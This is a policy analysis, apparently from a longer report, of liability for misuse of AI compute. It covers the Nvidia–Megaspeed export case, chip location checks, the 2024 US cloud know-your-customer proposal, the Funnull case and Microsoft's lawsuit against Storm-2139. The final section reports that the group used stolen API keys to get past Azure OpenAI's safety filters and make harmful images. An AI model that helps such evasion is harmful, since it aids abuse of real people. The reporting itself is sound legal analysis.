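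A definition based on what the customer can do would avoid most of these problems. It would cover any platform on which the customer can direct a large training run, whatever the provider calls the product, and would exclude services that only let the customer use a finished application. Access to a finished model is harder to classify, because a customer with enough access can use the model's answers to train another one. The November rule raises a smaller version of the same difficulty, because BIS aimed it at running advanced models as well as training them and extended it to "indirect" access. A provider whose Chinese customers send enough prompts to keep 800 chips busy has reason to ask BIS whether it needs a license.

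## Chipmakers: Nvidia and the data center company Megaspeed

Members of Congress are asking how much Nvidia knew, or should have found out, about Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. US authorities allege that Megaspeed diverted advanced chips to China. McQue reported that the company is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no public charges or court filings as of December 1.

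### Megaspeed's growth

In early 2023, about five months after the United States began restricting AI chip sales to China, the Chinese games company 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le. In November 2023, her company sold Megaspeed to a shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who now runs it. According to the Thai news site Thairath Online, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days after that sale, but Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that this happened four days after Megaspeed was created.

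According to the Thai account, a Singaporean owner took over Megaspeed in the same month that the US headquarters test began requiring a license for sales of advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent. The timing may be a coincidence, but it gave a seller reason to ask who was backing the new owner. In *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, Ganguly (2026) used corporate records to trace the company to past Chinese state investment. Past investment alone would not trigger the license requirement.

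C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, puts Megaspeed's Nvidia imports from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion, enough to buy about 92,000 chips at an assumed $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server. Thairath Online reports that the company held $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, about 1/800 of the import total. Young cloud companies often buy equipment with loans or customers' deposits, so a small bank balance doesn't prove that Megaspeed was a front, but a careful seller would want to know who advanced it billions of dollars.

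In October 2025 the Office of Senator Cotton published a letter summarizing a press investigation of Megaspeed. The reporters described purchases routed through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions, and nearly empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore. They also wrote that US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. That December, Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) reported Bloomberg's finding that the company had imported more chips than its known data centers seemed to be running. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so would a shortage of power or finished buildings. The boxed chips fit a shortage slightly better than smuggling, since they were still in Malaysia.

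### The investigations

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement it issued with the Department of Justice (2026) on November 17. In February 2025, Singapore began investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Commerce asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, US agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

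The handover is in dispute. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relayed a New York Times report that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators. Public Trust Tracker's timeline, which draws on the same reporting, dates the contact to August 2025. According to the timeline, the lawyer claimed to have a senior official's permission, but the investigators declined to meet, and the official told them to proceed "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Most of this comes from unnamed officials. If the details are right, they show that Nvidia tried to influence an investigation of its customer, but not that it succeeded.

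Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said on November 12, in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), that the authorities had found insufficient evidence of offenses by Alice Huang but had barred her from returning because she gave police inaccurate information. They had also asked for information about the US server maker Supermicro in 2025 but received little, according to Koh's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (2026). Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation in Singapore. On November 13, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether Megaspeed's local unit, SpeedMatrix, had re-exported chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

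Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in the second week of November after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, though the Justice Department says it has reached no conclusion and he says he does not believe it. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reported that the board reinstated him on November 23, apparently at President Trump's urging. Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang. The affair would affect Nvidia's liability only if he learned from it where Megaspeed's chips were going.

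The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist the same day, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Five days later, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center with links to Alice Huang. The server maker Gigabyte said a server found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips had originally gone to Malaysia (TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026). Neither report establishes that Megaspeed sent anything to Shanghai.

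Megaspeed says Alice Huang left on August 30, 2025, and that it has hired outside lawyers for an internal inquiry, according to Taiwanese reporter 黃's *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (2026). It has also announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. An audit would help more than further denials, because it could show that the chips are in Malaysia and not in China.

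At a Senate hearing on December 3, Jensen Huang said he now believes that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. He defended the company by calling the supply chain "very complicated" because Nvidia sells chips to computer companies that assemble the machines (PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026)).

### What each allegation would mean for Nvidia

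The public discussion often treats the suspicions about Megaspeed as one, but they have different legal consequences.

| If it is true that Megaspeed... | Was that unlawful at the time? | Nvidia's exposure |
|---|---|---|
| sent restricted chips to China | Yes, without a license | Mainly if Nvidia knew or helped, since Megaspeed made the transfer |
| was really run from China, or had a Chinese parent | Yes, from November 2023, because sales to it needed a license | Possible even without knowledge, if Nvidia was the exporter |
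| rented chips outside China to Chinese companies | Probably not, for ordinary rentals before November 2026 | Little for past sales |

The second allegation is the most dangerous for a seller. Under strict liability, forged ownership papers might reduce the fine but not eliminate it. But Nvidia would be strictly liable only if it was the exporter. If it sold the chips to a server maker in Taiwan that shipped the finished machines to Malaysia, the server maker reexported them, and the government would have to show that Nvidia knew enough to be responsible for the later sale.

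### A chipmaker's duties after a sale

US export law doesn't require chipmakers to track every chip they have sold. They must comply with any conditions in their licenses, keep records of their exports for five years, and produce those records when investigators ask, as Commerce asked Nvidia to do in May 2025. A general prohibition also bars them from servicing unlawfully exported items, and from selling or financing a chip when they know that a violation is about to happen.

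Suppose a chipmaker has sold 8,000 chips, through a server maker, for a data center in Malaysia. It has no further obligations as long as it hears nothing suspicious. Then its support staff receive error reports on fifty of those chips from a network address in Shanghai. The reports may not indicate wrongdoing, since an engineer can log in from anywhere, but they are a red flag. The chipmaker would be unwise to send replacement parts, or more chips for the same customer, until it has a good explanation. If the customer admits that the machines are in Shanghai, the chipmaker must stop servicing them.

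Like a cloud provider, a chipmaker has a reason to limit what it learns, because it is hard to accuse a company of ignoring error reports if it never built a system to collect them.

### Certifying the buyer's checks

In January 2026 the US government placed a stronger duty on exporters selling certain advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a license for these sales. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now consider each application individually if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and if the exporter makes a series of certifications. Some of these certifications protect American customers. For example, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed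 half the volume of that product sold for use in the United States.

The exporter must also certify that the buyer will run the required KYC checks on remote users. Its application must describe those checks and the site's physical security, and list remote users who are located in, or have an ultimate parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The exporter therefore vouches for the buyer's screening of customers whom the exporter may never deal with.

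Under the export regulations, a company's statement to BIS remains in effect until the company corrects it, so the certification still matters after the sale. An exporter that learns six months later that its buyer has stopped checking customers has to tell the government. If the buyer lied, an exporter that had asked for evidence, such as sample customer files, would have a reasonable defense, while one that had copied the buyer's brochure into the application would have a weak one.

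BIS seems to have expected little extra work. It predicted 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That estimate probably covers only filling in the form, because nobody could assess a data center's customer screening in 17 minutes. The work will take much longer if exporters take the certification seriously. Otherwise, the certification will mainly give prosecutors a document to use after something goes wrong.

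The rule would not have covered Megaspeed. It applies to exports from the United States to end users in China and Macau, and BIS kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. So a seller had to vouch for a Shanghai data center's customer checks, but not for those of a data center in Malaysia whose owner appeared to be Singaporean. The November 2026 rule narrows that gap by requiring licenses for most shipments to Malaysia and Singapore.

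### Nvidia's 51 percent rule

Nvidia has also reportedly set its own rule that data center customers must earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, and it later warned customers about legal exposure. A private rule like this can be stricter than the law, and a customer that doesn't meet it has no license to apply for or official to appeal to.

The revenue test makes some sense as a way to identify companies that are Chinese in practice. A company that earns most of its revenue in China is more likely to answer to someone there, and revenue is harder to disguise than share ownership. But the test works badly as a limit on Chinese access to computing. A cloud provider with $1 billion in revenue could earn $490 million of it from Chinese customers and still pass. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 28,000 H100s for a year, or 37 times the number that now requires a US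 license. A small provider with 100 chips that earns 60 percent of its revenue from one Chinese client would fail, although its rentals are lawful.

The test also depends on how the provider records its revenue. If a Shanghai company pays through a Singapore subsidiary, the provider may record the revenue as Singaporean. For these reasons, the rule seems stricter than the law requires for small providers and too lax for large ones. Checking who owns and finances the biggest buyers would be fairer and probably catch more, though it would also cost Nvidia more.

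Nvidia has less reason than its customers to worry about fairness. When demand exceeds supply, it can refuse a buyer in Kuala Lumpur that it doubts and sell the same chips to somebody else the next day. Nvidia loses almost nothing by refusing, but if the buyer was lawful, that buyer bears the loss.

### Checking where a chip is

C4ADS argues for "meaningful post-sale end-user verification". One technical way to do part of this is to have the chip prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a reply that reaches a server in Singapore after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within

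0.010 seconds × 200,000 kilometers per second ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers.

Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there needs at least 38 milliseconds, and would need 25 even if the signal traveled at the full speed of light. As long as the key stays in the chip, a smuggler can slow the reply but cannot get it there any sooner. A slow reply proves little because networks are often congested. The useful warning is when a chip stops giving fast replies or stops replying at all. Chips in boxes would not reply either, so someone would have to count them in person.

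The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks of some kind a condition of exporting advanced chips. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they received credible information that a chip had moved or that someone had tampered with it. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing optional software that lets data center operators keep track of their chips. Because the software is optional, a smuggler will not install it. A requirement for all chipmakers would also remove any advantage a chipmaker gains by not knowing where its chips are.

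One objection is that customers may distrust a chip that reports to an American company. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected security risks in its H20 chip, after US lawmakers called for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors and argued that remote off-switches would help hackers. That argument is much weaker against a timed reply, which reveals how far away the chip is but gives nobody control of it.

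A more basic limit of location checks is that they can't detect remote access. In the invented case, the Singapore company used chips that never left Norway, so every chip would have passed. Location checks could help settle the first allegation against Megaspeed, but not the third.

### Charges against sellers

So far, prosecutors have mainly charged traders who moved hardware rather than chipmakers. The joint statement by Commerce and Justice lists seventeen defendants in six US investigations into the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. In one of them, the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Prosecutors said they had used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips.

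Singapore has a larger case over servers, separate from its Megaspeed investigation. The servers came from Dell and Supermicro and went on to Malaysia, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 and told a court the next month that the transactions came to about $390 million. They brought further charges in July 2026, including fraud and money laundering. The Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) names the companies as Luxuriate Your Life and three members of the Aperia Group, none of which makes chips.

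Singapore brought fraud charges because it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The alleged crime is lying to the suppliers about who would end up with the servers. That makes the server maker the victim in Singapore, even though it could have violated US law by making the same sale. Singapore's approach also depends on evidence from abroad. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*, the home affairs minister said that Singapore has "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked the United States and Malaysia for information.

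### Should the chipmaker pay?

One argument for making chipmakers liable is that there are only a handful of them, so a regulator can supervise them more easily than thousands of resellers. Buyers who need the chips also have to accept the chipmaker's conditions. Nvidia chose Megaspeed as a partner, which is a closer relationship than an ordinary sale. Senator Cotton wrote that the purchases made up nearly two percent of a US company's worldwide data center sales, so the account would have been hard to overlook. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of the request for records. The joint statement gives no reason, but the timing suggests that legal pressure can change a seller's mind quickly.

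A fine alone may not put enough pressure on a chipmaker. Suppose a chipmaker earns $7 million on a $10 million order and the maximum fine is twice the order's value, or $20 million. If it has no other buyer, the sale is profitable on average as long as the chance of the maximum fine is below 35 percent. The government could also take away export privileges, but it may hesitate to punish a company that much of the American AI industry depends on.

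Huang's point about the supply chain is partly right and counts against liability, because a chip can change hands several times before anyone diverts it. Outsiders can see little of this trade, and their estimates of its size vary widely. Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026) quotes a CNN report that cites the research institute Epoch AI's estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips reached China unlawfully in 2025. CNN also cited Culper Research, which said that about a fifth of Nvidia's chip sales went to Chinese end users through illegal diversion and middlemen. Culper is a short seller, so it profits if Nvidia's shares fall. C4ADS, which counted only transactions it could document, found about $15 million of diverted or restricted chips outside the Megaspeed case.

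The government's own record also makes it hard to demand certainty from Nvidia. Commerce, which has powers that no company has, began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected the premises. More than a year after that inspection, it hasn't published an account of where the chips are. A chipmaker that had to pay for every diverted chip regardless of fault would refuse buyers in whole regions or charge all of them for the risk.

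But supply chain complexity is a weaker defense for Nvidia when the account is one of its largest. Nvidia could not have known what each of Megaspeed's tenants was computing, but it could have asked who was paying for billions of dollars of equipment before approving the company as a partner, and asked to see the chips installed before sending more. A negligence rule limited to sales to large buyers would make the chipmaker responsible for asking those questions and leave the screening of tenants to the companies that rent to them. It would also spare small buyers the kind of blanket test that Nvidia now reportedly applies.

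## Resellers: the US proposal to make cloud companies identify foreign customers

Often only a reseller knows a tenant's name, and the reseller may be in a country where American investigators cannot demand its files. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and be held responsible for foreign resellers that failed to do the same. Commerce had not made this a binding rule by December 2026. The proposal remains the most detailed American attempt to assign responsibility for identity checks when one company resells another's computing power.

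The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), combined orders from two presidents. Donald Trump signed the first in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets, then moving to new servers before investigators caught up. In October 2023, Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require reports on foreign customers that train large AI models and to extend identity checks to foreign resellers.

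The proposed identity checks had no minimum purchase size. They would have applied to any product that lets customers run their own software on rented processing, storage or networks, including free trials. A student in Brazil renting a five-dollar server for a weekend would have gone through the checks, and so would a developer renting 10,000 chips.

### What the provider would have had to collect

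Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to obtain the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, and means and source of payment, and find out where the customer would use the service. It would also have had to log the IP addresses from which the customer managed the account, with the date and time of each visit. Commerce left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. Many providers already collected most of the required information, so the larger change would have been having to verify it.

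Providers could verify customers through documents or in other ways, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" that they knew who the customer was. Each provider needed a written program setting out when it would refuse, restrict or close an account it could not verify, and what it would do for honest customers who failed the check. Providers had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

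A company opening an account also had to name its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own at least 25 percent of it or exercise "substantial control" over it. The test in export law instead depends on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Suppose no individual owns a quarter of the Chinese military supplier behind the invented Singapore company. The Singapore company should then name whoever controls the supplier, but it could falsely name a local director, and the provider might find nothing to contradict it.

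American customers would have been exempt from verification, since both orders were about foreigners. But providers would have had to question every customer to find out which ones were American. The exemption would also have given foreign fraudsters a reason to use stolen American identities. Commerce therefore proposed requiring "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American.

### When the reseller is abroad

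Commerce treated an American reseller as a cloud provider with its own duties, although the reseller could adopt its supplier's program by agreement. Commerce had less power over foreign resellers, so it required the American company that supplied them to ensure that each ran an identification program of the same standard. The company also had to certify each program to Commerce every year and produce a copy within ten days if asked.

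Suppose the cloud provider in the invented case is American and the reseller is Malaysian. If the provider received evidence that the reseller was not checking its customers, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. Once it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have thirty days to end the relationship. The same deadline would apply if continuing the relationship "otherwise increases the risk" of malicious use, as it would to some degree with almost any reseller. A cautious provider might end the contract at the first complaint, and the reseller's lawful customers would lose their service too.

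The draft left it unclear whether a provider would be liable if the reseller had deceived it. The section on resellers made the provider's duty depend on evidence and knowledge. But one of the listed violations, continuing to deal with a foreign reseller that had no proper program, did not mention knowledge. Commerce also wrote that unintentional violations were "more likely to result in civil penalties". Officials could have read these passages as imposing strict liability. A provider that had relied on forged documents would have argued that the more detailed section should govern.

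A more basic weakness of the reseller duty was that the provider would have collected the reseller's written procedures but not the names of the reseller's customers. Commerce had complained that investigators could not get those names by legal demand. Under its proposal, the reseller would have recorded the names, but the records would still be in Malaysia. Banks have a similar problem with their customers' customers. Commerce could have required resellers to leave a copy of each customer's file with the American provider, but resellers would object because the provider may be competing with them for the same customers.

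Commerce also decided that a foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company was not a US provider. A subsidiary in Dublin could therefore have signed up foreign customers without a direct duty to identify them. If it rented machines through an account with its parent, it might have counted as a foreign reseller, but Commerce did not address this.

### Reports on large training runs

A provider that knew a foreign customer was training, or could train, a large AI model usable in cyberattacks would have had fifteen days to report it. A foreign reseller would have had fifteen days to tell its supplier, which would have had to pass the report to Commerce within thirty days of the transaction. The report would have had to identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the dates of the training run and the type of chip. It would also have had to describe how the trained model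 would be secured and list any thefts or leaks of model weights in the past four years. Commerce estimated that a report would take twenty minutes on average, which seems possible only if the customer has already written most of it.

In one of Commerce's examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in someone else's data center. The American company, not the data center's owner, would have had to report this. In another, an American company invests in a foreign start-up, partly with computing credits. The investor would have had to report once it had reason to believe that the start-up would use the credits for such a model.

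The draft defined these models partly by what they could do, and its list of dangerous abilities included finding vulnerabilities in software, exactly what the invented tenant's model does. But a model also had to meet technical conditions that Commerce would publish later. Biden's order had set provisional ones: more than 10^26 operations, on a cluster in one data center with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. The invented cluster manages

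1,024 × (9.89 × 10^14 operations per second) ≈ 10^18 operations per second,

a hundredth of the required speed, and its whole run falls well short of the total. Unless Commerce lowered the numbers, nobody would have had to report the model that attacked the hospitals.

For these reports, Commerce proposed more lenient treatment of providers whose resellers failed to comply. A provider would have to make "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that its reseller complied. If it found a failure, it would first ask the reseller for proof that the problem had been fixed, and would suspend service only if the reseller still did not comply.

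### The exemption and the penalties

Some providers argue that they catch more abuse by watching how accounts behave than by asking for names. Under Commerce's proposal, a provider could apply for an exemption that replaced the identity checks with a program for deterring abuse. The provider would have to list warning signs, look for them, act on them and supervise its resellers. Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with law enforcement and shared information with other providers. Commerce could withdraw the exemption at any time.

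An exempt provider would still have had to file the reports on AI training and name any foreign customer that trained a large model, so it could not have stopped identifying customers altogether. The exemption removed only a duty owed to the government, so the hospitals could still have sued.

The maximum penalties were nearly the same as under export law, including prison for willful violations. If the hypothetical rental cost $2 per chip-hour, it would be worth about $2.9 million. The maximum civil fine, twice the value of the transaction, would be about $5.9 million, and none of it would go to the hospitals.

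Commerce could also have ordered providers to refuse or restrict accounts from a particular foreign person or a whole country, but only after weighing the harm to legitimate business. Even so, an order against a country would have been government-mandated de-risking. It would also have been slow, because providers would have had 180 days to comply, while Commerce was acting because hackers replace their servers quickly.

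### Objections from industry and researchers

Commerce estimated that the proposal would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total. The range is wide because Commerce didn't know how many companies resell cloud services. It assumed 25 affected companies for the low estimate and 1,837 for the high one, which comes to about $93,000 per company at the high end. It allowed twenty minutes of a manager's time, or $39, for each new account, and assumed a company would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year. That number of accounts is plausible for a small host but surely far too low for the largest clouds. A company that opened a million would spend $39 million on this step alone, unless it automated the checks. Commerce also left out foreign resellers' costs and any sales that American companies lost.

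The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called such checks costly, especially for small businesses, and "ineffective at reducing abuse of IaaS at scale", and asked the government to revise or rescind Trump's 2021 order. The i2Coalition, a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized companies, objected to the privacy risks, the scope and the unclear standards in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Commerce never formally replied to these comments, because an agency normally does that in the final rule. The draft does respond to similar objections from an earlier round of comments in 2021.

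Commerce responded to the complaint about cost by letting each company design a program to suit its size and risks. It refused to exempt small companies, arguing that attackers would use them. This argument is reasonable for hackers, who may need only one cheap server, but much weaker for AI training, because small web hosts don't have the equipment for it.

Commerce's answer on privacy was weaker. It wrote that the rule would be consistent with laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation, because either the law did not protect the information or an exemption applied. But European law does protect names, email addresses and login records that identify a person. An American legal duty is also not sufficient grounds for collecting them under European law, so a provider with European customers would have needed another justification, such as its legitimate interest in preventing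 abuse.

Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* describes a concern that honest foreign AI developers would move to providers outside the United States to avoid the checks. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the identity requirement "an important step" but advised Commerce to delay the AI provisions until allies had agreed to similar rules. This distinction makes sense because a developer planning a large training run has time to compare countries and a lot to keep secret, while few people would change providers because they were asked for a name and address.

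Evasion is the hardest objection to answer. ITIF, a technology policy institute, shared the government's goal but expected the measures to be ineffective, according to its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). Some commenters had warned in 2021 that skilled attackers would get around identity checks. Supporters can reply that false details are still useful, because a card number or login address that appears on forty accounts links them. How much this would help is unknown, and Commerce admitted that it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits.

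### The research proposals

Trump's order predates most of the research on cloud companies as AI regulators. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) borrows the idea of know-your-customer checks from banking but proposes applying them only above a threshold of computing power. The government would adjust the threshold over time so that it covered only developers of the most advanced models. Providers above it would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim argue that controls on renting can be more precise than controls on chip sales, since a provider can measure how much computing a customer gets and suspend access at any time, while a seller can't take back a chip.

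Heim, Fist and colleagues later described four roles for cloud companies in a March 2024 study. As securers, they protect models and data centers from theft and attack. As record keepers, they hold information that governments can request. As verifiers, they check what customers do, and as enforcers, they restrict customers who break the rules.

Commerce's draft included parts of all four but used a threshold only for the AI reports. The draft was meant to address both hacking and the training of advanced AI models. Hacking takes little computing, so identity checks that start at a high threshold would miss most hackers. But checking every small customer is an inefficient way to find the few who are training advanced models, since that takes a great deal of computing. Much of the opposition to the draft came from companies with thousands of small customers. Those companies would have had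 little to fear from Egan and Heim's version.

### What became of the proposal

Akin Gump expected Commerce to issue a final rule, but Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. This removed the presidential instruction to require the AI reports and the explicit instruction to impose the reseller duty. Trump did not revoke his own 2021 order then, and Commerce could perhaps still base a reseller duty on it because it mentions "sub-lessees".

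AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, described the proposal as unfinished in a version based on text from March 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a July 2026 summary of Commerce's plans, does not list it as pending, completed or withdrawn. The omission doesn't prove much because the summary covers only rules that affect international trade, though it does include several other rules on technology supply chains. Commerce has most likely let the proposal lapse without formally withdrawing it. The summary also lists a possible rule on risky transactions involving data centers, with no action expected within a year.

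Later export rules took up some of the same ideas for a much narrower group of customers.

| Role | The 2024 proposal | Export rules by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Report how the customer protects a large model | No general duty on cloud providers |
| Record keeper | Keep identity files, report large training runs | Exporters to China list certain remote users when they apply for a license |
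| Verifier | Check every foreign customer and its individual owners | Check for owners in China and other listed places |
| Enforcer | Close unverified accounts, drop resellers that fail | Refuse large Chinese-owned customers unless someone has a license |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have added security conditions for some data centers abroad, but BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. Like Egan and Heim's proposal, the rule that replaced it applies only at or above a threshold of computing power. But it does nothing about a hacker who rents one American server through a foreign reseller, which was the problem Trump's 2021 order was meant to solve.

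### Funnull

A well-documented case of that problem involves web hosting rather than AI chips. Funnull Technology, based in the Philippines, sold hosting and content delivery, a service that copies websites onto servers close to their visitors. In May 2025, the US Treasury announced sanctions on Funnull and its Chinese administrator, Liu Lizhi, in a statement titled *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*. According to the Treasury, Funnull bought internet addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and sold them to criminals, who used them for fake cryptocurrency investment sites. American victims reported losing more than $200 million in schemes linked to Funnull, an average of over $150,000 each.

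Cloud companies had several warnings before the sanctions. In 2024 Funnull acquired code that many websites loaded automatically, and altered it to send visitors to scam and gambling sites. Security researchers publicized this that summer. In January 2025 the security firm Silent Push reported that Funnull had rented more than 1,200 internet addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. Most were no longer in use, but Funnull kept acquiring new ones. Silent Push had traced the addresses through public records that connect website names to servers. The cloud companies could have used the same records, along with their own billing and login data, which Silent Push couldn't see.

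Amazon told the journalist Brian Krebs that Funnull had obtained the addresses by fraud and never paid for them, and that Amazon was losing money as a result. This is hard to reconcile with the Treasury's account of bulk purchases, unless Funnull did both. If Funnull bought openly as a reseller, the 2024 proposal would have required its suppliers to obtain its identification program, but such a program would have been worthless from a company that also gave criminals templates for scam sites. If Funnull used false accounts, it would still have met the legal definition of a reseller, but no supplier would have known to ask for a program. Verifying the people and payments behind new accounts might then have slowed it down. The thirty-day deadline for dropping a reseller would have helped little against a company that replaced its addresses every few weeks.

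The Funnull case supports the Chamber's argument for monitoring behavior more than it supports collecting names. But someone who pays with stolen details has also got past an identity check, so stricter checks on customers who want many IP addresses at once would probably have helped too.

The Treasury penalized only Funnull and Liu, by freezing any property they had in the United States and forbidding Americans to deal with them. It announced no penalty for any cloud company, and because the 2024 proposal was not law, none had broken it. The victims bore most of the loss. The sanctions did put Funnull's American suppliers at risk, because a company that deals with a sanctioned customer can face a civil fine even if it doesn't know who the customer is. The FBI published 548 of the linking records that Funnull used, which led to more than 332,000 website names. A cloud company can search its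 own network for those records, and one that never did so would have a harder time persuading the Treasury to reduce its fine.

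## Account holders and end users: Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen AI accounts

Identity checks at sign-up do not stop a thief who uses a genuine customer's account. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 for allegedly selling stolen access to its Azure OpenAI Service, which lets customers use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group and its buyers evaded the service's safety filters and made thousands of harmful images, including fake intimate images of celebrities.

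The group allegedly stole API keys, the codes that a customer's software sends with each request to show which account to charge. Each image therefore involved an end user who asked for it, an account holder who had lost control of a key, and Microsoft, the provider, which did the computing and charged the wrong party.

### The lawsuit

Microsoft noticed the misuse in late July 2024 and sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court on December 19. The case went to Judge Michael Nachmanoff, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which applies until a case is decided. These orders let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that after the filings became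 public in January 2025, suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and people in the group's online channels posted the lawyers' personal details.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants it accused of supplying the tools or the stolen access: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It also sued seven end users whose real names it did not yet know. Three of these users had apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules, but Microsoft sued them because using a stolen account is unlawful whatever the user does with it.

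Microsoft made seven claims. One relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, which in a case like this requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Microsoft said its investigation alone had cost far more. Two claims relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works or supplying tools for doing so. A trademark claim concerned images whose hidden data named Microsoft as their source. Microsoft also accused the defendants of racketeering, of trespassing on its computers and of interfering with its customers' contracts.

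The copyright claims let Microsoft seek damages without proving its exact loss. The act allows $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and Microsoft alleged at least 2,500 acts, so each of the two claims could bring between $500,000 and $6.25 million. Microsoft argued that its login and filtering software is a copyrighted work. That argument is a stretch, since nobody was trying to copy the software. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a federal appeals court refused to apply the act to a garage door remote because using the remote did not infringe any copyright. That decision does not bind the Virginia court.

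Microsoft did not sue for breach of contract. The defendants had used other people's accounts, so Microsoft could not easily argue that they had agreed to its terms. Internet Cases, a law blog, describes a separate suit in which Microsoft did claim breach of contract, against people it accused of opening more than 580 fraudulent accounts themselves.

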